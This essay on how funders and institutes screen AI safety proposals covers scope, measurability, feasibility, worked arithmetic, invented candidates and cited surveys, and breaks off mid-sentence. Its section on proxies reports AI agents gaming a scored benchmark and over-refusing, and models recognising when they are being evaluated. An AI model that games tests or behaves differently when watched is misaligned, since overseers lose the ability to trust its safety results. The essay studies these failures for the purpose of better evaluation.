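# Screening criteria for choosing among many possible AI safety interventions

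## What screening is and why criteria are written down

Screening is a quick first judgement that removes most proposals before anyone studies one in depth. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, screening is done mostly by funders, government institutes, AI laboratories and advisory groups. There are hundreds of proposals for making AI safer. Studying one properly takes a week or more, and the budget or agenda may have room for only ten, so most proposals will be rejected after a few minutes of attention. Some organizations reject them by instinct, while others write down their criteria in advance.

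A candidate is a proposal on the list. It is easiest to judge when it states who does what to which process, as in "Laboratories filter their training data before each training run." Published lists often include entries that are less specific. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a list of example interventions that includes both interpretability, a research field devoted to the inner workings of AI models, and running automated classifiers over training data to remove harmful content. Interpretability is a subject rather than a candidate, so nobody can rate it on the same scale as data filtering.

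### From the long list to the final choice

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently went through this whole sequence. Its Alignment Project funds research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI judged every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The awards date from 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the low-effort screening stage. Applicants had about a one in eight chance of being shortlisted, and those shortlisted had about a six in ten chance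 of being funded.

AISI's *How to apply* sets out separate steps for screening and full assessment. Staff check eligibility, then review a short expression of interest against the five criteria. Applicants who pass spend four weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors assesses the proposal before the funding decision. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and notification of the shortlist.

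Screening consists only of the eligibility check and the first review, which decide whether each candidate deserves more study. Ranking puts candidates in order and need not remove any. Charity Entrepreneurship, a British charity, researches ideas for new charities and helps founders start them. Its *Prioritizing Ideas* describes a ranking stage in which staff order about a hundred ideas, rule none out completely, and expect to study roughly the top third. Full evaluation examines a single candidate's evidence, its costs and how it could fail. The final choice is among the remaining candidates and can depend on things that no rating of a single candidate captures, such as whether the chosen set is varied enough.

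*Broadening the Definition of Decision Making* argues that research on choice has dealt almost entirely with how people pick the best option from a set and has overlooked how the options got into the set. In seven experiments, Van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach (1992), in *The effects of screening and task partitioning upon evaluations of decision options*, found that the information people had used to screen out unattractive options had virtually no influence on how they later rated the remaining ones. Repeating the information did not help, and the effect appeared even when somebody else had done the screening. An intervention that barely passed a feasibility screen may therefore look as feasible to the final panel as one that passed easily. The obvious remedy is to have the panel rate feasibility again, but this is a guess, since repeating the information did not help in the experiments.

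### What a first pass saves

Suppose a body has 200 candidates and a proper study takes 40 hours.

- Study everything: 200 × 40 = 8,000 hours.
- Give each candidate half an hour, then study the best ten: (200 × 0.5) + (10 × 40) = 100 + 400 = 500 hours.

At 1,800 working hours a year, the 8,000 hours would occupy one person for more than four years, while the 500 hours would take about three months. Doubling the first look to a full hour would add only 100 hours, the time needed for two and a half full studies, whereas doubling the number of finalists would add 400. The drawback of screening is that any excellent candidate among the 190 rejects is lost after only thirty minutes' thought.

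Real budgets have the same shape. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* gives the hours for each stage of a yearly search:

| Stage | Ideas left at the end | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 150–400 | about 50 |
| Quick prioritization | about 50 | about 120 |
| Sorting by evidence, paths to failure and rough modelling | about 15 | about 130 |
| Expert interviews and the main doubts about each idea | about 10 | about 150 |
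| Deep study | 2–4 | 700–900 |

The stages take 1,150 to 1,350 hours in total, with about two thirds of that spent on the deep studies. Quick prioritization removes far more ideas than any other stage and takes roughly a tenth of the time. In that stage, two researchers rate each idea independently, each spending two to twelve minutes on it.

In 2020 Charity Entrepreneurship began with more than 1,000 ideas and allowed twenty minutes for each, or about 330 hours in all. It set aside at least 3,200 hours for deep studies, which covered ten ideas in each of four cause areas at 80 hours per idea. Studying 1,000 ideas that deeply would have taken 80,000 hours. The charity's *Idea Sort Report* acknowledges that dropping an idea after twenty minutes may seem harsh, but argues that every research team does the same informally when it looks into one area and not another. Early impressions have a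 mixed record at the charity, since about half of its top charities came from ideas that had looked very strong within the first hour of research and the rest were surprises. That record covers only ideas that survived long enough to be studied, so it cannot show how many good ones were dropped early.

Funders can also save applicants work by asking for a short submission first. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, a call for research proposals with about $40 million in funding, asked for 300 words before anything longer. A more drastic way to save work is to rule out whole areas before listing any projects. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens to review AI safety work, and he had three months. He listed projects in only two areas, advocacy about the risks of AI and the effects of advanced AI on animals, and picked four of them. He left out technical safety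 research because he judged that it was better funded and that he had less expertise in it. He explained this choice openly, but he did not rate any projects in that field.

### Three criteria and where they come from

A first screening can rely mostly on three criteria. Scope covers remit, which is what the screening body is allowed and wants to consider, and reach, which is how much of the risk a candidate intervention would affect if it worked. Measurable improvement means that a named indicator would improve on a baseline within a stated time. Feasibility means that specific actors could carry out the intervention with specified resources in a stated time.

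Lists like this have a fairly short history in AI safety, most of it connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. In 2012 the staff of GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), observed that large foundations choose their causes almost entirely "from the heart". Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* proposed four qualities to look for instead: a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, a shortage of people able to close the gap through markets or politics, a shortage of other strong philanthropists, and good results from the philanthropists already working on the cause.

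The list of criteria soon shrank to three. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) looked for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability, and planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes and about three months on each of a few. A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky defined the three criteria for policy work. Importance was the benefit of a small, medium or large victory, tractability was the prospect of winning one, and crowdedness was the amount of existing advocacy with similar goals. Neglectedness, the opposite of crowdedness, is how little others are already doing. According to the EA Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a formal version in late 2014, in which the three factors multiply to give the good done per extra person or dollar.

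Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, the current successor to the 2012 essay, puts significantly more weight on importance than the funder did in its early years and somewhat less on tractability, because a cause that looks intractable in year two may become tractable by year five. Oehlsen (2024) adds in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that the three criteria are proxies for cost-effectiveness, used when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

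The trio of importance, tractability and neglectedness overlaps only partly with the three screening criteria. Importance corresponds closely to reach. Tractability resembles feasibility, but it measures how much progress additional money or work would produce. A test suite that one laboratory can build in six months is feasible even if a second grant would add nothing to it. The screening criteria omit neglectedness, which a funder will usually want to add back because its money may merely replace someone else's. The trio omits measurable improvement, probably because Karnofsky was choosing whole fields of work, and a field seldom has a single indicator of success as an individual intervention can.

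### The case for explicit criteria, and its limits

The most obvious benefit of written criteria is consistency. Coefficient Giving admits its criteria are imperfect but keeps them because they let it compare very different problems in the same way. Without written criteria, a tired reader may reject candidate 12 for its cost and accept candidate 160 for its novelty. Two people using the same criteria can still reach different answers, since they may mean different things by "feasible". Charity Entrepreneurship has people rate candidates independently and then meet, which at least reveals such differences.

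Written criteria also give outsiders something specific to dispute. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this point and adds that scoring forces the scorer to spell out assumptions. How much outsiders can challenge depends on how much they see. In *Feedback wanted* (2025), one person describes scoring 130 ideas for contributing to AI safety, many of which had seemed fine but turned out on inspection to be bad, and posts a shortlist of 12 for criticism. One reader replied that influential people already recognised the point of one proposed article. But the post leaves out the scoring method and the individual ratings, so readers could dispute the results but not the steps that led to them. A score without reasons is little better than a verdict without reasons, so each score needs a line of explanation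 beside it.

Setting criteria in advance can also guard against favouritism. *Constructed Criteria* reports three studies in which participants chose between male and female applicants for gender-stereotypical jobs. Participants redefined what the job required to match the credentials of the applicant of the preferred gender, rather than misjudging the applicants' strengths. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. Choosing safety interventions differs from hiring, and a panel may have subtler reasons than gender for its favourites, but the mechanism carries over easily. A panel that likes a proposal can always decide that the proposal's strong point is what matters. Criteria written after the panel has read the proposals would not prevent this, because the remedy in the studies depended on committing to criteria beforehand.

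### The case against

Numerical scores look more precise than the raters' knowledge justifies. Karnofsky said in 2014 that his team could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important or a relatively unimportant one, but had limited confidence even in that. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, two points represent a factor of ten, so a three-point gap literally means that one problem is about thirty times as pressing as another. Yet the organisation treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. Charity Entrepreneurship's five-minute, first-pass estimates of cost-effectiveness varied even more, with one idea valued at about 0.3 and another at 723,000,000.

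The objection is right about fine distinctions, but a first pass needs few of them. It only has to find the clearly weak candidates, and a coarse scale can do that even if it can't settle the order of the top five. Charity Entrepreneurship converted its very rough estimates into percentiles, so that a tenfold error moved an idea only slightly. *Feedback wanted* found that the top 12 had similar scores and sought more information, which is the sensible response to a near tie.

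A more serious objection is that people fit the criteria to an answer they already have. Karnofsky also acknowledged that reflecting on which causes seemed most promising often led his team to change the criteria. 80,000 Hours points out that a motivated person can also push a problem up or down the ranking by changing how it is defined. For example, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it.

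Some of this revision is honest learning, since a rule that throws out a candidate every informed person thinks strong may well be at fault. Revision does damage when people make it quietly, knowing which candidates the change will affect. A screening body can guard against this by fixing the criteria and the wording of the candidates before anyone rates them, recording any later change, and rerunning the whole list under the new rule. Charity Entrepreneurship sets aside about 30 hours to design its decision process before it collects any ideas. A determined panel can still choose criteria at the outset that suit its friends, but others can use the record to hold it to account.

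### Six invented candidates

The ratings in the example below run from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). They are invented to illustrate the later arithmetic and are not evidence about the real merits of any proposal.

| Candidate | Reach | Measurability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Incident reporting: laboratories report harmful failures of their systems to a common body | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B. Tamper-resistant hardware for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would copy | 5 | 3 | 2 |
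| C. Open resource hub: a free public collection of safety tools and guidance | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D. Third-party audits before a laboratory releases a model | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E. Test suite for agent oversight: standard tests of whether people can supervise AI systems that act on their own | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| F. International agreement on the pace of AI development | 5 | 2 | 1 |

No candidate is best in every column. An organization that cared only about reach would keep B and F, while one that cared only about feasibility would start with C and drop F first. C has the lowest reach of the six.

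## Scope: which candidates are considered and how much risk they reach

Screening for scope means checking whether a candidate falls within the screening body's remit, which is a yes-or-no question, and then judging its reach, or how much risk it addresses, which is a matter of degree. Remit depends on who is screening, so it changes when a list passes from one organization to another, but the candidates' reach stays the same.

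Suppose a funder of technical research screens the six invented candidates above. Candidate F, an international agreement on the pace of AI development, has the top rating for reach. But the funder does not pay for diplomacy, so a staff member enters 1 out of 5 under "scope". A foreign ministry later borrows the spreadsheet, takes the 1 to mean that the agreement would achieve little, and drops a candidate it was well placed to pursue. Separate columns for remit (yes or no) and reach would have prevented the mistake, provided that staff also rated the reach of ineligible candidates.

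The extra ratings take little work when most entries are eligible. The James Lind Alliance (JLA), a British body, brings patients and clinicians together to choose questions for health research. Its *Foot Health PSP Engagement Summary* reports 609 submissions from 253 people, and only 20 fell outside the remit. A body with a narrow remit may have to exclude hundreds of entries, in which case a short reason for each group would be enough.

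Remit is also different from power, since an advisory group may be free to consider a measure that only a laboratory could carry out.

### The question sets the remit

When an organization asks others for ideas, the wording of its request determines much of the scope. MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* collected 208 project proposals from 48 experts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, several government AI safety institutes and research organizations such as METR and RAND. Interviewers told the experts to assume unlimited money and talent and to name the top interventions that would have a substantial impact within two years. The projects also had to make the expert feel "substantially better" about humanity's course with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society radically.

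Experts could assume unlimited money and talent, so they had no reason to leave an expensive idea off the list. The two-year horizon discouraged slow work, such as training a new generation of researchers. Ideas also had to have a substantial effect, so an expert with a cheap fix for a small problem would probably have left it out. The question did not restrict subject matter, and the answers fell into eight domains, including technical alignment research, international coordination and crisis preparedness.

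The interviews began as preparation for a retreat run by Halcyon Futures, where senior participants stress-tested and prioritized the proposals. The project summary does not include their criteria or the resulting ranking. MxSchons then shared the report with the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders as a planning resource. A funder who starts from the 208 proposals therefore has to screen them again, and cost is the obvious first criterion because the experts answered as if it did not matter.

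A different question produces a different list of candidates. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research, which excluded proposals such as treaties. It defined tractability as the ability to make significant progress with $10 million, so the experts would probably have given a low tractability rating to a research programme that needed a billion dollars, though the Peregrine interviewers would have welcomed it.

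A funder can also set a softer limit by stating a preference. In its call for technical research, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it cared more about inputs that accidentally trigger bad behaviour in a model than about inputs that instruct the model to do harm. Researchers who study deliberate attacks could still apply, but many would sensibly go elsewhere. A shortage of such proposals would therefore reflect the funder's wording much more than the supply of ideas.

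Lists compiled from documents can also leave out candidates. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 measures from published frameworks. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) argues that a classification built only from such literature omits what organizations do after real incidents, and adds new categories from incident records. A screening body that relied on the frameworks alone would not have considered those responses.

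### Two deliberate restrictions

Researchers at Google DeepMind drew their limits mainly around what they could foresee. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the laboratory's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean, roughly, AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

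- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems, and no single one is at fault.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because ordinary engineering practices such as testing work well against them, which makes severe harm less likely and leaves less risk for other interventions to reduce. They left out structural risks because these fall largely outside an AI developer's remit. Each tends to need its own approach, often a new norm or institution, which a developer is badly placed to supply. They call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work in the plan, so its absence does not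 mean they rated it low.

The plan also limits current work to risks that could follow from foreseeable capabilities, and postpones other risks until there is evidence about how the capabilities behind them arise. Safeguards designed too early rest on thin evidence and may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary, but waiting for proof of a risk is dangerous when the first incident could be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues postpone work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because nobody knows which of its capabilities would need new safeguards. Goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns during use, is also postponed because they judged that current models learned too weakly in use for it to happen.

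This policy is safe only if AI advances without large sudden jumps, an assumption that Shah and colleagues state and defend at length. The policy also needs a signal for when to reconsider deferred candidates. For goal drift, Shah and colleagues advise developers to keep monitoring how well models learn in use, and they cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that skill. Scores on the original version have since risen steeply. Solving puzzles is a long way from acquiring new goals, but a body that deferred a candidate in 2025 based on how well models learned in use should reconsider it.

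Dickens limited his review to policy for more practical reasons. He had less expertise in technical work and doubted he would recommend any alignment research even if he studied it. Within policy, he preferred advocacy to research, and cited an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber advocates by three to one. There is a good case for reviewing only areas one knows well, since a rating from someone who doesn't know a subject adds little except noise. The drawback is that readers learn nothing from the recommendations about the areas left out.

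Dickens's treatment of six other topics is harder to defend. He first listed them as separate project ideas, including the welfare of digital minds, the misuse of AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control to AI systems. He then grouped them as "non-alignment risks" and set them all aside with the single argument that if transformative AI can help solve them, there is little benefit in working on them now, and if it cannot, there is little hope of solving them in time. He adds that they are arguably as important as alignment and much more neglected, and that the decision deserved more attention than he gave it.

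The argument fits some of the six much better than others. Half of DeepMind's plan deals with misuse, and it relies on methods that developers can start using now, such as restricting access to dangerous capabilities. If Dickens had kept the topics separate, he would have needed a separate reason for dropping misuse. DeepMind's plan excludes gradual disempowerment because it is a structural risk, and Dickens's review excludes it because time is short. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, but if every organization reasons the same way, nobody will study the problem. Publishing a list of exclusions at least lets other organizations see the gap.

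### A scoped list without a ranking

Some exercises, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), define a scope but do not rank the candidates within it. The Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee drew research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed scientific review, and from more than a dozen existing agendas, then revised the draft through several rounds of comments to find the points of broad agreement. The document covers technical research, chiefly on general-purpose AI, and excludes policy research. It groups the topics into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

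*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still excludes policy research, but adds societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also lists about 35 research directions that experts consider most urgent in seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. The list is again unranked.

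A hundred people from rival companies and governments can agree that a topic belongs on a list far more easily than they can agree on its rank, so the process was likely to produce an unranked list. A funder with money for five directions still has to choose them from a long, carefully checked list. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. Candidates that would change those incentives are mostly matters of policy, which the remit left out.

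### What counts as one candidate

The 35 directions overlap. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data appears under biological and chemical security, child safety, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A screening body could count it as one candidate or three.

Published exercises differ widely in the unit they use. O'Brien and colleagues list 105 research areas. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* groups 831 measures into 23 subcategories and four categories, so the same material could yield 831, 23 or four candidates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists problems and matches them to the actors best placed to address them, but deliberately proposes no solutions. Until a problem is paired with an action, nobody can say how much risk the action would remove.

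Dickens gives an example of a proposal that doesn't name anyone who could start work on it. An AI company could carry out "representation of animals in AI decision-making", but AI companies are not the ones looking for projects. He would reword the proposal so that a nonprofit uses its connections at a company to persuade or pressure the company into doing it.

What counts as one candidate can decide which candidates make the short list. Suppose the six invented candidates would each remove the following share of total risk if they worked: the international agreement (F) 8%, secure hardware (B) 7%, audits (D) 6%, incident reporting (A) 5%, the agent test suite (E) 3% and the resource hub (C) 1%. The short list takes the four with the greatest reach. Suppose somebody then splits audits into three candidates, one each for cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control.

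| How the list treats audits | Short list | Places for audits |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, worth 6 | F, B, D, A | 1 |
| Three candidates; raters give each the 6 that belongs to audits as a whole | F, B and two of the three audits | 2 |
| Three candidates; raters give each its own share, 2 | F, B, A, E | 0 |
| One package with incident reporting and the test suite, worth 14 | The package, F, B, C | 1, shared with A and E |

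The audits are the same in every row. Splitting a topic into several candidates helps it when raters respond to the topic's general importance and hurts it when they rate each piece strictly. Merging three candidates into one frees places for others, which here benefits the resource hub, the weakest of the six.

A workable rule is to split a proposal when different people could adopt its parts separately and the parts would earn different ratings, and to merge parts that would achieve little without each other. Some cases are still hard to decide. Dickens notes that safety testing requirements, limits on training, on-chip monitoring and export controls are independent policies that could go into the same bill or separate ones. They are four candidates when considered as policies, but a group deciding which bill to draft may have to treat them as a single candidate.

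The body should settle the unit when it fixes the wording of the candidates, before anyone rates them. The JLA's foot health exercise combined 589 eligible submissions into 30 questions before participants prioritized them. The expert exercise *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also merged closely related areas.

### Many small reductions or one large one

Some candidates slightly reduce many risks, while others greatly reduce one. They can be compared by reach, the fraction of total risk a candidate would remove if it worked. Calculating reach involves multiplying each risk's share of the total by the fraction of that risk the candidate would remove, then adding the results.

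Suppose there are ten risks. Incident reporting would remove 2% of each, so it removes 2% of the total, however the total divides among the ten. A specialized safeguard would remove 40% of a single risk and leave the others alone:

- If that risk makes up 5% of the total, the safeguard removes 0.40 × 5% = 2%, the same as incident reporting.
- If it makes up 15%, the safeguard removes 6%.
- If it makes up 1%, the safeguard removes 0.4%.

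Breadth protects against being wrong about which risks are large, but it has no value in itself. Severity ratings like those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could help estimate the shares of risk, although that study did not cover how well any mitigation works.

Experts have supported broad candidates. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 measures. Three measures received more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas covered: incident reporting and security information sharing, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. This is decent evidence that the three are useful across many risk areas. But the percentages show how many experts agree, not how much risk a measure removes, so a measure that every expert expects to help slightly can rank above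 one that half of them expect to help enormously.

The think tank CFG used a stricter test of breadth for European AI policy. It chose twenty options that each perform well in all five of its scenarios, arguing that betting heavily on one outcome leaves Europe unprepared for the others. Such a test can reject the option with the larger expected effect. If the five scenarios are equally likely, an option that removes 3% of the risk in each averages 3%, while one that removes 20% in a single scenario and nothing in the others averages 4% but fails the test. The stricter test makes sense when nobody can put believable probabilities on the scenarios, or when having no protection in the scenario that occurs would be much worse than a slightly lower average.

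Broad claims need more checking than narrow ones, because it is easy to claim that a candidate helps a little with everything. If incident reporting actually removes 0.5% of each of the ten risks instead of 2%, its reach falls by three quarters, but a rater could hardly notice the difference in any one risk. One safeguard is to count a risk only when the proposer can explain how the candidate would reduce it.

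The fraction also depends on how many organizations act. Shah and colleagues point out that if only one developer safeguards its system against misuse, an attacker can switch to a less secure one. A safeguard that would cut misuse by 30% if the whole industry adopted it may therefore achieve almost nothing at one laboratory, even one with a third of the market. Filtering training data across the industry and filtering it at a single laboratory are different candidates and should get different ratings for reach.

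### Measures with no direct effect

Some candidates reduce risk only by making other measures work better. Secure evaluation infrastructure, for example, lets outsiders test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. If audits depend on this infrastructure, it should score above zero for reach, even though it doesn't reduce risk on its own.

It makes sense to credit an enabling measure only with the difference it makes. Suppose audits would remove 4% of total risk with today's access and 6% with secure infrastructure. The infrastructure then has a reach of 2%, and audits still have a reach of 4%. Crediting each with the full 6% would give a total of 12%, twice the true figure. If audits were impossible without the infrastructure, neither would achieve anything alone, so the two should be treated as one candidate. If no laboratory would agree to audits even with the infrastructure,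 the infrastructure gets no credit for them.

Interpretability is a harder case because its benefits are further off. Shah and colleagues class it as an "enabler", along with safer design patterns and better estimates of a model's uncertainty. They name specific uses for it, such as catching a misaligned model that tries to pass its tests and checking whether a model's explanation of an answer matches its actual reasoning, but concede that the research had not yet made these uses possible. Any credit for reducing risk therefore depends on the research succeeding and a laboratory using the results. Dickens is suspicious of indirect work, and of research in particular because he enjoys it and thinks researchers overrate its value.

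A body that screens one risk at a time tends to undervalue enabling measures, which help other interventions work, because each looks minor beside the direct remedies for that risk. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* lists five directions that cut across all seven of its policy areas: agreed risk thresholds, secure evaluation infrastructure, safety practices within organizations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. Most of these help people see a problem or act on it. Such candidates need a separate review, in which the proposer names the other measures that would improve and says by how much. A general claim to support the whole field is not enough for a rating.

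## Measurable improvement: what would show that a candidate worked

A candidate offers measurable improvement if somebody can say beforehand what observation would show that it had worked. "Laboratories train their models to resist jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get around a model's safety training, would meet this criterion only if the proposer added a prediction. For example, the proposer could predict that the share of harmful requests the models answer on a named test would fall from 12% to 7% within six months, and would fall by less at laboratories without the training.

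The longer version has five parts:

- Indicator: what somebody counts, here the share of harmful requests that a model answers.
- Baseline: the value before the change, 12%.
- Comparison: what would have happened anyway, judged here from the other laboratories.
- Size of change: five percentage points.
- Time: six months.

The comparison matters because models change for many reasons. If the share falls from 12% to 9% at laboratories that did not add the training, the training accounts for only two points of the five-point drop at those that did. Even two may be too high, because the laboratories that volunteer for extra training may be the careful ones, whose models would have improved faster anyway.

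Some of the worst risks have never happened, so there is no baseline from which to measure a reduction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, where the lack of historical rates makes estimates hard to calibrate.

### A clear result can be small or beside the point

Measurability is how easily people could see a change, regardless of how much the change matters. A panel that cared only about clear results would choose the open resource hub (C) over the international agreement (F), because the hub's visitors could be counted every day, while diplomats might argue for years about whether the agreement had slowed anything down. Yet in the earlier example, the hub would remove only 1% of total risk, and the agreement would remove 8%.

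An indicator can also improve while harm stays the same. Each of the six invented candidates has an obvious indicator with an obvious weakness:

| Candidate | Possible indicator | How it could improve without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|
| A. Incident reporting | Reports filed per year | Laboratories report trivial failures and hide serious ones |
| B. Tamper-resistant hardware | Hours a hired team needs to extract the weights | Thieves bribe an employee instead |
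| C. Open resource hub | Downloads | Few people use what they download |
| D. Third-party audits | Share of releases audited beforehand | Auditors find problems and the laboratory releases the model anyway |
| E. Test suite for agent oversight | Share of harmful actions that supervisors catch in the test | Supervisors pay less attention at work than in the test |
| F. International agreement | Computing power used in the largest declared training runs | States move their training to undeclared sites |

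A successful incident-reporting scheme can also appear to have failed. Suppose laboratories have 100 serious failures a year and disclose 20 of them. A reporting scheme then helps them learn from each other, so failures drop to 80, but the laboratories now disclose 60% of these, or 48. The public count has more than doubled, although actual failures have fallen by a fifth. The proposer of such a scheme needs an indicator that does not depend on how much laboratories disclose, such as the number of failures that independent testers find in a fixed sample of systems.

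### Counting rare harms takes decades

The most direct indicator of safety would be the number of serious incidents. Suppose AI systems cause an average of ten a year and a candidate would reduce that to eight. The reduction would be very valuable but hard to detect. With an average of ten, chance alone could easily produce a year with seven incidents or thirteen, so a single year with eight wouldn't show that the candidate worked.

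Researchers commonly want a test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and that detects a real change 80% of the time. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number of years of records needed on each side of the change is roughly:

years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

Here *a* is the yearly number of incidents before the change and *b* the number after it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference a − b is the change to be detected, and the sum a + b represents the noise, since the variance of a random count is roughly equal to its average. For a fall from ten incidents a year to eight, the formula gives 7.84 × 18 ÷ 4, or about 35 years of data before the change and another 35 after it.

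| Incidents per year, before and after | Time needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0.8 | about 350 years |
| 10 to 8 | about 35 years |
| 10 to 5 | just under 5 years |
| 100 to 80 | about 3.5 years |
| 1,000 to 800 | about 4 months |

A less demanding standard doesn't help much. A body that tested only for a fall in incidents, and accepted one false alarm in ten, would still need about 20 years of data before the change and 20 after. No laboratory will be running the same systems by then. The amount of use will have changed too. If people used AI twice as much after the change, incidents would rise from ten to sixteen even if each use were 20% safer.

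### Proxies and how they fail

The last row of the table shows why screeners use proxies. A proxy is an indicator that people expect to move with the harm and can observe sooner or more often. If there are a thousand near misses a year, a 20% fall shows within months, and a laboratory can ask a model a thousand test questions in far less time. But screeners have to assume that the proxy does move with the harm, and recent experiments have shown two ways in which this assumption fails.

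One risk is that people, or machines, start trying to improve the proxy measure instead of reducing the harm. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to make language models safer and scored the results on benchmarks, which are standard public tests. In a side experiment, the agents' score came from a single benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two related benchmarks that did not count towards the agents' score, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model got worse.

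A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar result. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap in one team, 24% in another and 79% in the third. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's best method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was close to zero.

Many of the agents' methods simply taught the model to refuse more often. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so screening on the safety score alone would have favored the methods that failed. In the worst cases, the model answered only about 6% of harmless requests.

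Using several benchmarks and holding another back solves much of this problem, but it does not make the top of the ranking reliable. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. One of the weakest methods scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. Four methods are too few to be conclusive, and a similar audit for prompt injection did show a slight gain at the top, from 2.5 to 2.1. In both cases the proxy separated bad methods from decent ones far better than it separated decent ones from the best, which is acceptable for a first screening.

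A proxy can also fail in a way peculiar to AI, if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

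Li and colleagues chose the questions that best drew out each model's ability, so their result concerns what models can do when asked. It does not establish that models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or that doing so changes their behavior. There is some evidence that they do consider it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested 20% of the time early in its training and 80% by the end.

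A model may recognize that it is being evaluated without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell evaluation prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of this awareness was measured.

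Test recognition is a particular danger for candidates that involve training. If a method makes a model both better behaved in tests and better at recognizing them, nobody can tell how much of the improvement will carry over to real use. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased test recognition. A screening body could reasonably ask proposers to plan for the same check.

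### What 53 experts expected to improve

Most candidates reach a screening body before anyone has tried them, so the body relies on opinions about what they would improve. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is useful here because its questionnaire explicitly mentioned measurement. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers typical of the areas in question, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The published response rate is 10.6%, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. About half the respondents who described themselves were academics, and only one gave government as a main affiliation.

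Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated research areas within them, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Each of the 105 areas came with two statements:

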